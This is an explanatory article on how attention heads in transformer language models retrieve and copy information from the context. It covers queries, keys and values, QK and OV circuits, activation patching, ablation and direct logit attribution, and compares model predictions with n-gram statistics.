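# How attention heads in language models retrieve information from the context

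## How a language model turns its context into a next token

Attention heads are small units inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models. They retrieve information from the text in the model's context. When someone pastes a contract into a chatbot and asks for the notice period, attention heads retrieve the number from the contract. No other part of the transformer could do this, as following a single prediction from start to finish shows.

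A language model takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. The context is all the tokens available to the model at that moment. The probability of the next token given the context is written P(tₙ₊₁ | t₁, …, tₙ), and multiplying together these probabilities for each token in a text gives the probability of the whole text. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the insides of language models, treats the decoder-only transformer as the predominant design. In that design, each position in the text can read only from itself and earlier positions.

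### One prompt, step by step

A reader expects the prompt "Mira keeps the key in a teapot. The key is in the" to continue with "teapot". If the vocabulary has no entry for "teapot", and the word becomes two tokens, "tea" and "pot", then the prompt has 14 tokens, including the full stop, and the expected continuation is "tea" followed by "pot".

The model first swaps each token for its embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) that training has fixed for that vocabulary entry. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. From here on the model works with 14 vectors, one for each position, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part (often called an MLP), and each part adds its result to the vector it started from:

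x′ = x + attention(x, vectors at earlier positions)

x″ = x′ + feed-forward(x′)

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, and what one layer has added stays there for later layers unless one of them actively cancels it. (The equations leave out a rescaling step, layer normalisation, which most accounts of this kind set aside.)

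The attention part consists of several heads working in parallel. At each position, a head scores the current and earlier positions for relevance by comparing vectors called queries and keys. It turns the scores into weights that sum to one, uses them to average vectors called values from those positions, and adds the result to the current position's vector. The feed-forward part processes each of the 14 positions separately, using the same learned weights. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result to the vector at that position.

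In most recent models, the vector at position 14, the final "the", starts out identical to the one at position 3, because both positions hold the same word and these models supply information about word order inside the attention step. The model computes its prediction from the vector at position 14 alone, so an attention head has to bring "tea" there from position 7, since no other part of the model can move information between positions.

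Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer that has no layers and converts each embedding straight into a prediction. At best, such a model can approximate bigram statistics, which describe how often one token follows another in the training text. It could learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but after "the" it would always give the same prediction, whatever text came before it. Adding feed-forward layers would not change that, because the output would still depend on one token. In a model with attention, information from "tea" can also reach the last position indirectly. One head might carry it to the second "key", a feed-forward layer might transform it there, and a head in a later layer might carry it the rest of the way.

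After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at position 14 by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. The result is a score for every token, its logit. A function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

P(w) = exp(z_w) / Σ_v exp(z_v)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If "tea", "lock" and "door" were the only candidates and had logits of 6, 4 and 3, their probabilities would be about 84, 11 and 4 percent. Adding the same amount to all three logits would change nothing, so only the differences between them matter. The effect of a push also depends on where it starts. Two extra units would lift "door" from 4 to 24 percent, but "tea" only from 84 to 98. Researchers who want to compare the contributions of different components therefore usually count in logits.

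### The generation loop

The software that runs the model then picks a token, either the one with the highest probability or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. If it picks "tea", it appends that token to the context, which now has 15 tokens, and runs the model again to get a prediction at position 15. Judging from "tea" alone, the next token could be "bag", "cup" or "spoon", but the heads can also read the earlier "tea" and the "pot" that came after it. This process repeats until the model produces an end-of-text marker or the software reaches a length limit.

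The architecture does not distinguish tokens the model generated from tokens a user typed, so attention heads read both in the same way, even when a generated token is wrong. Earlier positions never attend to later ones, so their vectors stay the same as the text grows. The software can therefore store what the heads need from those positions instead of recomputing it at every step.

### Two sources of a prediction

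The answer to the teapot prompt is in-context information, because the model could not have learned from other texts where Mira keeps the key. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in" to explain its methods. The expected continuation, "Rome", does not appear in that prompt, so the model has to supply it from what training stored in its weights, which is called parametric knowledge.

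Most predictions draw on both the context and what the model learned in training. Even for the teapot prompt, the model needs learned English to predict a place after "The key is in the". Roughly, attention handles the context and feed-forward layers hold the facts, but attention also helps the model use those facts. The survey by Zhang and colleagues describes experiments on factual prompts in which feed-forward layers retrieved a fact early on, at the tokens that name the subject, and attention later carried it to the final position. In the Colosseum prompt, the learned answer likewise has to move from "Colosseum" to the last "in".

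Experimenters can distinguish answers drawn from the weights from those drawn from the context by controlling what the prompt contains. In *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025) gave models questions in two forms. The closed-book form kept contextual information to a minimum, so a correct answer had to come mainly from the weights. The open-book form included a passage altered to state a false answer, so a model that gave that answer must have taken it from the context. They estimated each attention head's contribution in each condition and labelled the 100 heads at one extreme "in-context heads" and the 100 at the other "parametric heads". The parametric heads are another reason not to equate attention with the use of context.

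### Testing what a component does

A plot showing a head at position 14 attending strongly to "tea" would be evidence that the prediction depends on that head, but not proof. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews a series of studies in which attention patterns could change drastically while the predictions stayed the same. For stronger evidence, researchers change something inside the model and observe the effect on the output.

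The bluntest way is ablation, which means disabling a component and measuring what the model loses. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros, while mean ablation replaces it with its average over many texts, which is closer to what later layers normally receive. Either way, the experiment needs a control, because removing any 20 heads might do some damage. Using a version of Llama 3.1 with 1,024 heads, Kahardipraja and colleagues removed in-context heads and asked open-book questions, then removed parametric heads and asked closed-book ones. Recall, a measure of how much of the reference answer appears in the response, fell by 14 to 64 percent with 20 heads removed and by 44 to 69 percent with 100 removed, depending on the dataset and setting. As a control, they removed randomly chosen heads, which barely affected the answers. The effect also held on a second set of questions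 that weren't used to select the heads, so it is unlikely to be the result of a lucky selection.

Ablation mainly tests whether a component is necessary, and a null result is weak evidence that it is not. Some models have backup heads that contribute little until another head fails, then replace much of its effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which this compensation made up about 70 percent of the lost effect, so an important head may look minor. Ablation can also make a component look more important than it is. Replacing its output with zeros may give the rest of the network a value it never receives in normal operation, and the damage may then come from that unusual input instead of the missing information.

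A more basic control than random heads is to run the whole analysis on a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases in which established methods produced plausible explanations for untrained networks. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study that found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead salmon.

Activation patching is more targeted than ablation. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect. For example, one prompt has Mira's teapot and the other has a lunchbox (again two tokens, "lunch" and "box"). During the lunchbox run, the experimenter replaces one internal vector, such as one head's output at position 14, with the vector from the same place in the teapot run. If the model now gives "tea" a higher probability than "lunch", that vector was sufficient to change the prediction. Patching from the lunchbox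 run into the teapot run tests whether the original vector was necessary for predicting "tea".

Heimersheim and Nanda stress that spoiling a head and restoring it can give different results. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, spoiling one changes nothing, but restoring one brings the answer back. If the answer needs both heads, spoiling either one breaks it, but restoring only one has no effect. They prefer to measure the outcome as the difference between two logits, here "tea" minus "lunch", and to check each logit separately, because a patch that merely damages the model can also shrink the wrong answer's lead.

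Patching and ablation can disagree even when both are done correctly. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that in an idealised model, each patch on its own can flip a decision while no single ablation does. For example, suppose that two heads each add 0.5 to the lead of "lunch" over "tea" in the lunchbox run, and that each adds 0.7 in favour of "tea" in the teapot run. Ablating one head in the lunchbox run leaves "lunch" ahead by 0.5. Patching that head instead puts "tea" ahead by 0.2, because the patch removes 0.5 in favour of "lunch" and also adds 0.7 in favour of "tea".

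A patching result covers only the prompts tested, and only the difference between them. The teapot and lunchbox pair would not reveal a component that treats both words alike, such as one that promotes containers in general. A patched run is also artificial because it combines internal vectors from two different texts. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common interventions push a model's internal vectors outside the range that real inputs produce. This is often harmless because later layers ignore the deviation, but it can also activate a pathway that the model never normally uses, so that the model gives the expected answer for the wrong reason.

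It is still unclear how often that happens in practice. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, looked for signs of it in unmodified models. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions depended on activity outside the normal range of individual units. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 percent did so on one grammar task, but there the experimenters used optimisation to search for a direction to patch and excluded the direction believed to be genuine. Their check can miss pathways whose units all stay within their usual ranges, so the low figures do not rule the problem out. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining patching with ablation, fresh prompts and control patches of unrelated states, which seems sensible.

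The third method, direct logit attribution, needs no intervention. The final vector at position 14 is a sum: the embedding of "the", plus everything that every head and every feed-forward layer added there. The logits are therefore a sum as well, and each component has its own share. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the share of component c in the logit of token w as

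direct effect = (output of c at the last position) · (unembedding column of w)

where the dot stands for multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up. Researchers usually treat the final rescaling step as a fixed factor so that the sum still holds. A head's output is itself a weighted sum over the positions it read, and *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) uses this to divide a head's direct effect by source token. For the teapot prompt, such a breakdown would give the part of a head's push towards "tea" that came from position 7.

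This takes little compute and covers every component in a single run of the model. But it measures only what a component adds directly to the final score. An early-layer head that moves information to the second "key" for a later head to use may have almost no direct effect on "tea", even if removing that early head would greatly lower the score for "tea".

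## What the context adds to training statistics

The simplest way to predict the next token is to count. An n-gram model extends the bigram statistics of the previous section to longer sequences. It is in effect a table that lists the sequences of n − 1 tokens in the training text, together with what came next each time:

P(w | last n − 1 tokens) = count(last n − 1 tokens followed by w) / count(last n − 1 tokens)

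In purely statistical continuation, the prediction depends only on how often each token followed the same words in the training data.

For the teapot prompt, a 4-gram model looks up the last three tokens, "is in the". If that sequence occurred 1,000 times in the training text and "middle" followed it 40 times, the model gives "middle" a probability of 4 percent and "tea" a probability near zero. Replacing the teapot with a lunchbox would not change these probabilities, because the first sentence is outside the three-token window.

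A wider window would include that sentence, but the table would have no entry for the longer sequence. Presumably nobody had written about Mira's teapot before, so both counts in the formula are zero. *N-gram Language Models*, teaching material from Stanford University, explains that counting whole sentences fails because there are too many possible sentences and never enough text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible sequences of five tokens, and a training text of five trillion tokens contains at most five trillion of them.

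When a sequence has no match in the training text, the usual remedy is backoff, in which the model drops the earliest token and searches again until it finds a match. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) let n, the length of the sequence, be as large as the data allowed. For each position in a set of human-written test documents, they searched 360 billion tokens of training text for the longest match to the words just before that position. They had first removed training documents that overlapped heavily with the test documents.

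At half of the positions, the longest match was six tokens or fewer. The method gave the actual next token a probability above one half in 47 percent of cases, compared with 29 percent for a 5-gram model. Where at least 15 tokens matched, it did so in more than 75 percent of cases. The method was good at finishing long words, common phrases and names that had already begun, such as "Trinity College" after "Tr". It was poor at predicting the first token of a name, probably because a few matching words carry too little information about the subject.

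### A random passphrase

Suppose a prompt begins "The passphrase is k7w2p", changes the subject, and ends "As stated above, the passphrase is". Someone drew the five characters at random from 26 letters and ten digits, and each character is one token. There are 36⁵ = 60,466,176 possible passphrases, all equally likely. A model that relies only on training frequencies has, on average, at most a 1 in 36 chance of guessing each character and a 1 in 60,466,176 chance of guessing the whole passphrase.

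More training data would not help, because even if the corpus contained every one of these codes, how often "k7w2p" occurred in it would have no bearing on a random draw. Widening the n-gram window to include the first mention is also infeasible. The table would need 60,466,176 rows just to predict the first character, and as many again for every change to the text between the two mentions.

A model that can find the earlier mention and copy from it needs only one procedure for all the codes. In effect, it takes its n-gram counts from the prompt instead of the training text. If it gives each correct character a probability of 99 percent, the whole code has a probability of about 95 percent.

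Researchers usually express such differences as loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of zero means the model was certain and right. With natural logarithms, the best possible guesser has a total loss of 17.9 on the five characters, and the copying model has a total loss of 0.05.

### N-gram rules as a description of real models

Ordinary text is much more predictable than a random code, so training frequencies might still account for most of what a transformer predicts. Nguyen (2024) tested how much they account for in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, using rules somewhat looser than plain n-grams. For each of the last seven tokens, a rule keeps the token, drops it, or accepts any token in its place. It then counts what followed the resulting pattern in the training text.

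For example, one test story contained the words "Roxy loved to climb". After "Roxy loved to", the transformer's top prediction was "play". The rule that came closest matched a full stop, any one token, and then "loved to". Its top prediction was also "play".

There are 378 distinct rules of this kind. For each prediction, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's. The rule's top token matched the transformer's 79 percent of the time for a 160-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories, and 68 percent of the time for a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on Wikipedia.

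These figures are less impressive than they look, because Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the transformer's answer, and with hundreds of candidates, one will often agree. Plain backoff over seven tokens, which is fixed in advance, matched the transformer only 57 percent of the time on the stories and 44 percent on Wikipedia. Nguyen therefore calls the rules a description, not an explanation. They can't be used to tell in advance which parts of the context will matter for the next prediction, and attention selects those parts.

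The approximation also works better for predictions that vary little between training runs. Nguyen trained five copies of the story model on the same data in different orders. When the five made nearly the same prediction, some rule usually came close to it, even if the context was rare in the training text, but no single rule could fit them all when they disagreed. Nguyen did not study learning from the prompt, and thought it was clear that the best models of 2024 already went well beyond such rules.

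Larger models show a similar dependence on simple statistics. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined 1,418 training snapshots of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They tried to predict the log-probability that a model gave to a word from the word's overall frequency, its 5-gram probability, and its similarity in meaning to the words before it. The share of the variation that these measures explained peaked early in training at 86 to 98 percent, depending on the model. It then fell, most in the largest Pythia models, but remained at half or more.

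The snapshots also show that predictions first resembled plain word frequencies, then bigram probabilities, then the probabilities of progressively longer n-grams. As the match with longer n-grams improved, the match with shorter ones got worse.

The test material favours a high score, though. Michaelov and colleagues presented each word in a single sentence, so the model had no earlier paragraphs to retrieve information from. They also excluded sentences with a capitalised word anywhere but at the start, which removed most names. A model could therefore score high on this test and still rely heavily on its context when given a contract.

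### Loss by position

One way to measure the use of context is to compare the loss at different distances into a text. Lin, Nikishin and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting Transformer*, define the loss at position i as an average over M texts:

L(i) = (1/M) Σⱼ −log p(actual token at position i of text j)

If the curve keeps falling, the model is benefiting from the growing context. If it flattens after position k, the model is getting little from tokens more than k positions back. Lin and colleagues trained models with 760 million parameters on texts of 16,384 tokens. The transformer's loss fell throughout. For recurrent models, which compress all earlier tokens into a fixed-size memory, the loss began to level off at about 5,000 tokens and had stopped falling by 10,000.

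Perplexity, a more familiar measure, can mislead here because it is the exponential of the average loss over the whole text up to some length. Suppose the loss is 3 for each of the first 1,000 tokens and 2 for every token after that. The average loss is 2.5 after 2,000 tokens and 2.1 after 10,000, so perplexity keeps improving long after the model has stopped benefiting from extra context.

Some researchers reduce the curve to one number by subtracting the average loss around token 500 from the average around token 50. A large value does not necessarily mean a better model. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard three-billion-parameter model with a "looped" one, which runs the same block of layers several times. The looped model's loss fell more between early and late tokens, but it started higher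 and was still higher at the end of the text.

Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, ran four models on web pages and found that the loss was still falling at around 10,000 characters of context, or roughly 2,000 tokens. On poetry, the loss did seem to approach a plateau. About half of the decline in the models' average uncertainty came from tokens they could predict almost with certainty, a group that grew as the context got longer. When Scheibner and colleagues followed one model through training, its loss with short contexts soon came close to its final value, while its loss with long contexts improved much more slowly.

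Loss could fall at later positions because the model copies from earlier passages, which would produce a growing group of near-certain tokens. It could also fall because a longer text gives more evidence about its topic and style, which helps the model predict every later word even if it retrieves nothing specific. Scheibner and colleagues consider a hidden common factor of this kind as an alternative to direct links between distant passages. Loss by position alone cannot distinguish the two explanations.

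### Full context against truncated context

A more direct test is to have a model predict the same token twice, once from the full context and once from only the end of it. Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, took tokens that a model predicted correctly and confidently from the full context. For each token, they looked for the shortest stretch of preceding text from which the model still ranked the correct token first, at least 20 percentage points ahead of the runner-up. They began with the last 32 tokens and extended the stretch step by step, masking everything before it.

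The experiment covered three models with seven or eight billion parameters and six collections of text, including news articles, meeting transcripts, government reports and book chapters. The longest contexts had about 7,000 tokens. In 75 to 80 percent of cases, the last 96 tokens or fewer were enough.

This share counts only the tokens that the models predicted well. More cases needed a long context when Vakilian and colleagues applied a stricter criterion, which required the whole set of probabilities, not only the top token, to match the full-context prediction closely. At the strictest setting, a sizeable group needed nearly all of the text, mostly among the shorter documents.

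A prediction made from a short context is also not necessarily a statistical continuation. The whole teapot prompt fits within 32 tokens, and so would a passphrase repeated one sentence later. Both would count as short-context predictions in this experiment, although the model could not get either answer from training frequencies.

The predictions that do need distant text can be the ones users care about most. Vakilian and colleagues compared each model's probabilities given only the last 32 tokens with its probabilities given the full context. Where the two differed enough, the researchers boosted the tokens that the full context had made more likely. On questions about stories, this raised the word overlap between Llama 3 8B's answers and the reference answers from 24 to 32 on a 100-point scale. The average overlap improved for every combination of model and question set they tested.

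A prediction that depends on distant text may need very little of it. In *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers*, Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues (2025) trained a model on passages of 64 tokens, with an adjustment to the position numbers that let it handle 128. Its perplexity fell from 17.59 on 64 tokens to 14.74 on 128, so it used the longer context.

The experimenters then tried to find out which distant tokens in each 128-token passage had helped to predict its last token. They hid the tokens in the first half one at a time, and kept the five whose absence most reduced the probability of the correct last token. The most recent 64 tokens plus those five gave roughly the same loss as the full passage. The pattern also appeared in a model trained on 128 tokens from the start, and when one model selected the five tokens for the other. Golowich and colleagues suggest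 that the pattern may be a property of the text more than of any particular model.

The passages were very short, so it is unclear whether five tokens would be enough in a long document. The selection also used the correct next token, which a model does not have when it generates text. The model's attention heads have to find the useful positions without that token, and those positions can change with every prediction.

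### Do models "only continue text statistically"?

In a broad sense, language models reproduce the statistics of their training text, since training adjusts their weights to make that text more probable. The same process produces their ability to read from the context. Documents repeat names, numbers and phrases, and a model that can copy them has a lower loss, so training favours weights that copy.

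People who make this claim often mean the stronger claim that a model's output only recombines word sequences that were common in its training data. The results of Nguyen and of Michaelov and colleagues lend this some support for ordinary text, where a common continuation is often the right one. The passphrase is a clear counterexample. Someone who had memorised the entire training data but had not seen the prompt could only guess the code. The model learned how to find the code during training, but the code itself may appear nowhere in the training data.

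An experiment by Kapl and colleagues shows that a model can take an answer from the context using a procedure it learned in training. They trained small transformers on sequences of labelled images of handwritten characters. Each sequence contained four labelled examples of each of two characters, followed by one more image whose label the model had to predict. The experimenters assigned the labels 0 and 1 afresh in every sequence, so the weights could not store the answer, and guessing would be right half the time. All four designs they tested were close to 100 percent accurate. The models had learned the procedure over up to a million training steps on sequences built in the same way.

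In another version, each character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could either read the label from the examples or memorise it. Kapl and colleagues tested reading on unfamiliar characters with newly assigned labels, which the model could not have memorised, and memory on familiar characters with no matching example to read from. The ability to read labels from the context rose early in training, then gradually declined as memorisation improved. A transformer can therefore partly lose the ability to use its context if its weights can supply the same answers, which matters when the context and the weights conflict.

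## How one attention head finds and copies information

To help predict "tea" at position 14 of the teapot prompt, a head has to give position 7 a high weight and then write something at position 14 that raises the logit of "tea". Four matrices control how it does this. Training sets their values, which are then the same for every prompt.

### Queries, keys and weights

Let xᵢ be the residual-stream vector at position i as it enters the head, written as a row of d_model numbers. The head multiplies it by three of its matrices:

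qᵢ = xᵢ W_Q (the query)

kᵢ = xᵢ W_K (the key)

vᵢ = xᵢ W_V (the value)

The query works like a search term, the keys like labels to compare it with, and the values like the content filed under each label. All three are much shorter than xᵢ. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a translation system with d_model = 512 and eight heads per layer, each with queries, keys and values of d_head = 64 numbers.

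The score of source position j for destination position i is

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d_head  if j ≤ i

sᵢⱼ = −∞  if j > i

The second line is the causal mask. During training, a model predicts every token of a text in parallel, and without the mask a head could copy the correct token from the next position.

Dividing by √d_head keeps scores from growing with the number of entries in the query and key vectors. If the entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product of a query and a key has variance d_head. With 64 entries, a typical dot product is therefore about 8 in size. With two positions, a lead of 8 would give the higher-scoring one 99.97 percent of the weight. Dividing by √64 reduces that lead to 1 and the weight to 73 percent. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that extreme weights left training with almost no gradient, the signal used to adjust the matrices.

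The attention weights are the softmax of these scores:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

where m runs over all positions. Masked positions get a weight of zero, because exp(−∞) = 0. (Most recent models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, so that distance affects the score.)

Suppose a head with d_head = 4 has the query vector (2, 2, 0, 0) at the final "the". Its key vectors are (3, 1, 0, 0) at "tea", (1, 0, 0, 1) at the first "key" and (0, 0, 2, 1) at "Mira". The dot products are 8, 2 and 0, and dividing by √4 gives scores of 4, 1 and 0. If the other eleven positions score too low to matter, the exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, and the attention weights are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017.

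The weight on "tea" depends on the other positions' scores as well as its own. If one more position also scored 4, the weight on "tea" would fall to 0.48, even though the query and the key for "tea" had not changed.

### What the head writes

The head averages the values using these weights and multiplies the result by its fourth matrix, W_O, which turns d_head numbers back into d_model numbers:

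oᵢ = (Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ) W_O

The model adds oᵢ to the residual stream at position i. Vaswani and colleagues instead describe joining all the heads' averages end to end and multiplying the result by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's average by its own block of that matrix and adding up the outputs. One head's output can therefore be studied by itself.

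Values can differ in length from keys, and in this example they have two entries: (3, 0) at "tea", (0, 2) at "key" and (1, 1) at "Mira". Their weighted average is about (2.83, 0.11). Suppose W_O maps each pair (a, b) to the long vector (a, b, a + b, 0, …, 0). The head then writes about (2.83, 0.11, 2.94, 0, …, 0).

The head's effect on the logits depends on the unembedding vectors. If the vector for "tea" has a 1 in its first entry and zeros elsewhere, and the vector for "lock" has a 1 in its second entry and zeros elsewhere, the head adds 2.83 to the logit of "tea" and 0.11 to that of "lock". Neither candidate's logit depends on the third number, but a later layer could still use it. If the rest of the model gives "tea" a logit of 1 and "lock" a logit of 3, and these are the only two candidates, the head raises the probability of "tea" from 12 to 67 percent.

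As described earlier, a head's direct effect on a logit splits by source position. Writing u_y for the unembedding vector of token y,

contribution of position j to the logit of y = aᵢⱼ × (vⱼ W_O · u_y)

| Source | Score | Weight | vⱼ W_O · u for "tea" | Contribution to "tea" | Contribution to "lock" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tea" | 4 | 0.936 | 3 | 2.81 | 0 |
| "key" | 1 | 0.047 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
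| "Mira" | 0 | 0.017 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

In a real model the final rescaling comes between the head and the logits. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, deal with it by replacing u_y with

d_y = w / √(Var(x) + ε) ⊙ (u_y − ū)

where x is the final vector, w holds the learned scales of the normalisation, ε is a tiny constant, ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and ū is the average unembedding vector over the vocabulary. Subtracting ū removes any push that a head gives to all tokens alike, which softmax would ignore anyway.

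### Where to read and what to write

The four matrices only ever act in pairs. Elhage and colleagues therefore multiplied each pair out:

sᵢⱼ = xᵢ W_QK xⱼᵀ / √d_head, with W_QK = W_Q W_Kᵀ

oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ W_OV, with W_OV = W_V W_O

The QK circuit, given by W_QK, determines where the head reads. The OV circuit, given by W_OV, determines what it writes once the attention weights are set. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" describes a thought experiment in which the model runs twice. The first run records every attention weight, and the second keeps them fixed at the recorded values. In a model without feed-forward layers, and ignoring normalisation, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens.

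Both matrices have d_model rows and columns, but their rank is at most d_head. So a head from the 2017 translation model can read at most 64 independent directions of a 512-dimensional stream, and write to at most 64. Two heads can easily use parts of the stream that don't overlap.

In a model with one attention layer and nothing else, each circuit can be written as a table with an entry for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary. The QK circuit gives a score for each pair of destination and source tokens, and the OV circuit gives the effect of each source token on each possible next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues searched the tables for large entries and found, for example, a head that made "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at".

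The same head also had to raise the probability of "bay" after "keep … in" and "mind" after "keep … at". Its OV circuit acts on "keep" alone, so it promotes both words regardless of the destination token. The destination token affects only how strongly the head attends to "keep". Elhage and colleagues call such errors bugs and often found them.

A head copies if its OV circuit raises the logit of the token it attends to. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" counted such heads using the eigenvalues of the OV circuit's matrix. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were mainly copying. The measure describes an average, so a head that passes it can still lower the logits of particular tokens it attends to.

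### Why high attention does not prove that a head supplied the answer

A position's contribution to a logit depends on its value as well as its attention weight. Suppose another head gives 0.936 of its attention to "Mira" and 0.047 to "tea". If the value at "Mira" would add 0.1 to the logit of "tea" at full weight, and the value at "tea" would add 10, then "Mira" contributes 0.09 and "tea" contributes 0.47, which is five times as much with a twentieth of the attention.

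A head can give a token a large attention weight yet copy little from it. This happens in practice because softmax weights must sum to one even when nothing in the context is relevant. Elhage and colleagues observed that heads then rest on a default token with a small value vector (later work calls such tokens attention sinks), so they prefer to plot each weight multiplied by the length of the value vector. Among ordinary words, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* that those with a specific meaning, such as "Newton", lined up more strongly than vague ones, such as "he", with the directions that OV circuits read, so heads could write more from them.

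Even a long value vector may carry something other than the answer. In some models, Elhage and colleagues saw heads that copied a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words. Such a head could attend strongly to "tea" but copy only the fact that it is a singular noun. A head's OV circuit can also lower the logit of the token the head attends to.

The source vector also contains information about more than its own token. By the middle layers, earlier heads may have copied information from "key" or "Mira" into the vector at position 7, and the head at position 14 may be reading that instead of "tea".

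### How heads in different layers combine

A first-layer head could not produce the scores in the worked example for the right reason. Its query at position 14 comes from the word "the" and its key at position 7 from the word "tea", and neither of them indicates that anyone is looking for a key or that the key is in the teapot. Earlier heads have to add that information. Elhage and colleagues distinguish the ways in which a later head can use it:

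- In Q-composition, an early head copies "key" from position 11 to position 14, and a later head builds its query from it.
- In K-composition, an early head marks position 7 as the place where the key is, and the later head's key at that position includes the mark.
- In V-composition, an early head copies "tea" from position 7 to position 8, and the later head fetches it from there.

Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, often drastically. V-composition doesn't change where the later head attends, but lets it pass on information that the early head has already moved. If the early head attends from position 8 to position 7 with a weight of 0.8, and the later head attends from position 14 to position 8 with a weight of 0.9, the pair acts like one "virtual" head that attends from position 14 to position 7 with a weight of 0.72. The virtual head's OV matrix is the product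 of the two heads' OV matrices.

In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, K-composition mattered most, and removing all two-step routes (virtual heads) barely changed the loss. They later found a bug in their measurements, and the corrected figures showed more composition than the original ones, though K-composition remained important. Virtual heads may matter more in deep models, because the number of possible pairs of heads grows with the square of the number of layers.

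GPT-2 small uses all three kinds of composition to complete "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to" with "Alice". Wang and colleagues identified this circuit of 26 heads in 2023 by patching. Some heads detect that "Bob" occurs twice, and a few of these rely on keys to which earlier heads have added information about the preceding token. The output of the detecting heads enters the values of intermediate heads, which then change the queries of the heads that copy a name so that they attend less to "Bob".

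Chen and colleagues tested whether they could recover these connections without patching. They started from the receiving heads and divided each head's contribution among the earlier components that built its query, keys and values. Over 100 prompts, the expected group of heads appeared in the expected branch at least 95 percent of the time, with a median rank of 3 or better. The intermediate heads ranked first among the inputs to the name-copying heads' queries and appeared every time, but they ranked tenth among the inputs to those heads' keys and appeared less than half the time.

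Because the method measures contributions, it can give a lot of credit to components that don't matter for the task. Components in the first layer received a lot of credit on these prompts, but almost as much on control prompts that removed the task. Most heads in the known circuit appeared much less often on the control prompts, with drops of 30 to 70 percentage points in layers 2 to 6. Comparing the two kinds of prompt therefore helps identify the components that matter.

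### Splitting an attention score into features

Tracing a query back to earlier heads shows where its information came from, but not what that information means. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, introduced QK attribution to describe the match between query and key in terms people can read. The method needs a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that expresses each residual-stream vector as the sum of a few active "features", a constant and an error term. Each feature is a direction in the residual stream, and researchers label it by looking at the texts that activate it.

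Since the score is linear in both the query-side vector and the key-side vector, it splits into one term for each pair of features. In the notation used here, the equation in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) becomes

sᵢⱼ = (1/√d_head) Σ_f Σ_g z_f(i) z_g(j) (d_f W_QK d_gᵀ) + remaining terms

Here z_f(i) is the activation of feature f at position i, and d_f is its direction. The remaining terms involve the constant and the error. The factor in brackets depends only on the weights, so researchers can compute it once for all prompts. A breakdown of the score of 4 for "tea" might show 3 from a "place expected" feature at position 14 paired with a "container" feature at position 7, 1.5 from "key" paired with "location of the key", and −0.5 from everything else.

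Kamath and colleagues also calculated what each head did with its attention. Their "head loading" is the per-position contribution described above, but calculated for a feature of the next layer instead of the output token.

They applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continued with "Sally". The heads that carried the name tended to attend to names in general, and they also matched on a feature for names of aunts and uncles. When they removed that feature only from the keys of the important heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common aunts' names.

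When the text contained "Aunt Mary Sue" and ended with "Aunt Mary", two matches added to the attention score between the final "Mary" and "Sue". The "Mary" feature in the query matched the "token after 'Mary'" feature in the key, and the aunt-or-uncle feature in the query matched the same feature in the key. The cross terms were weak, so the head was in effect checking two criteria at once.

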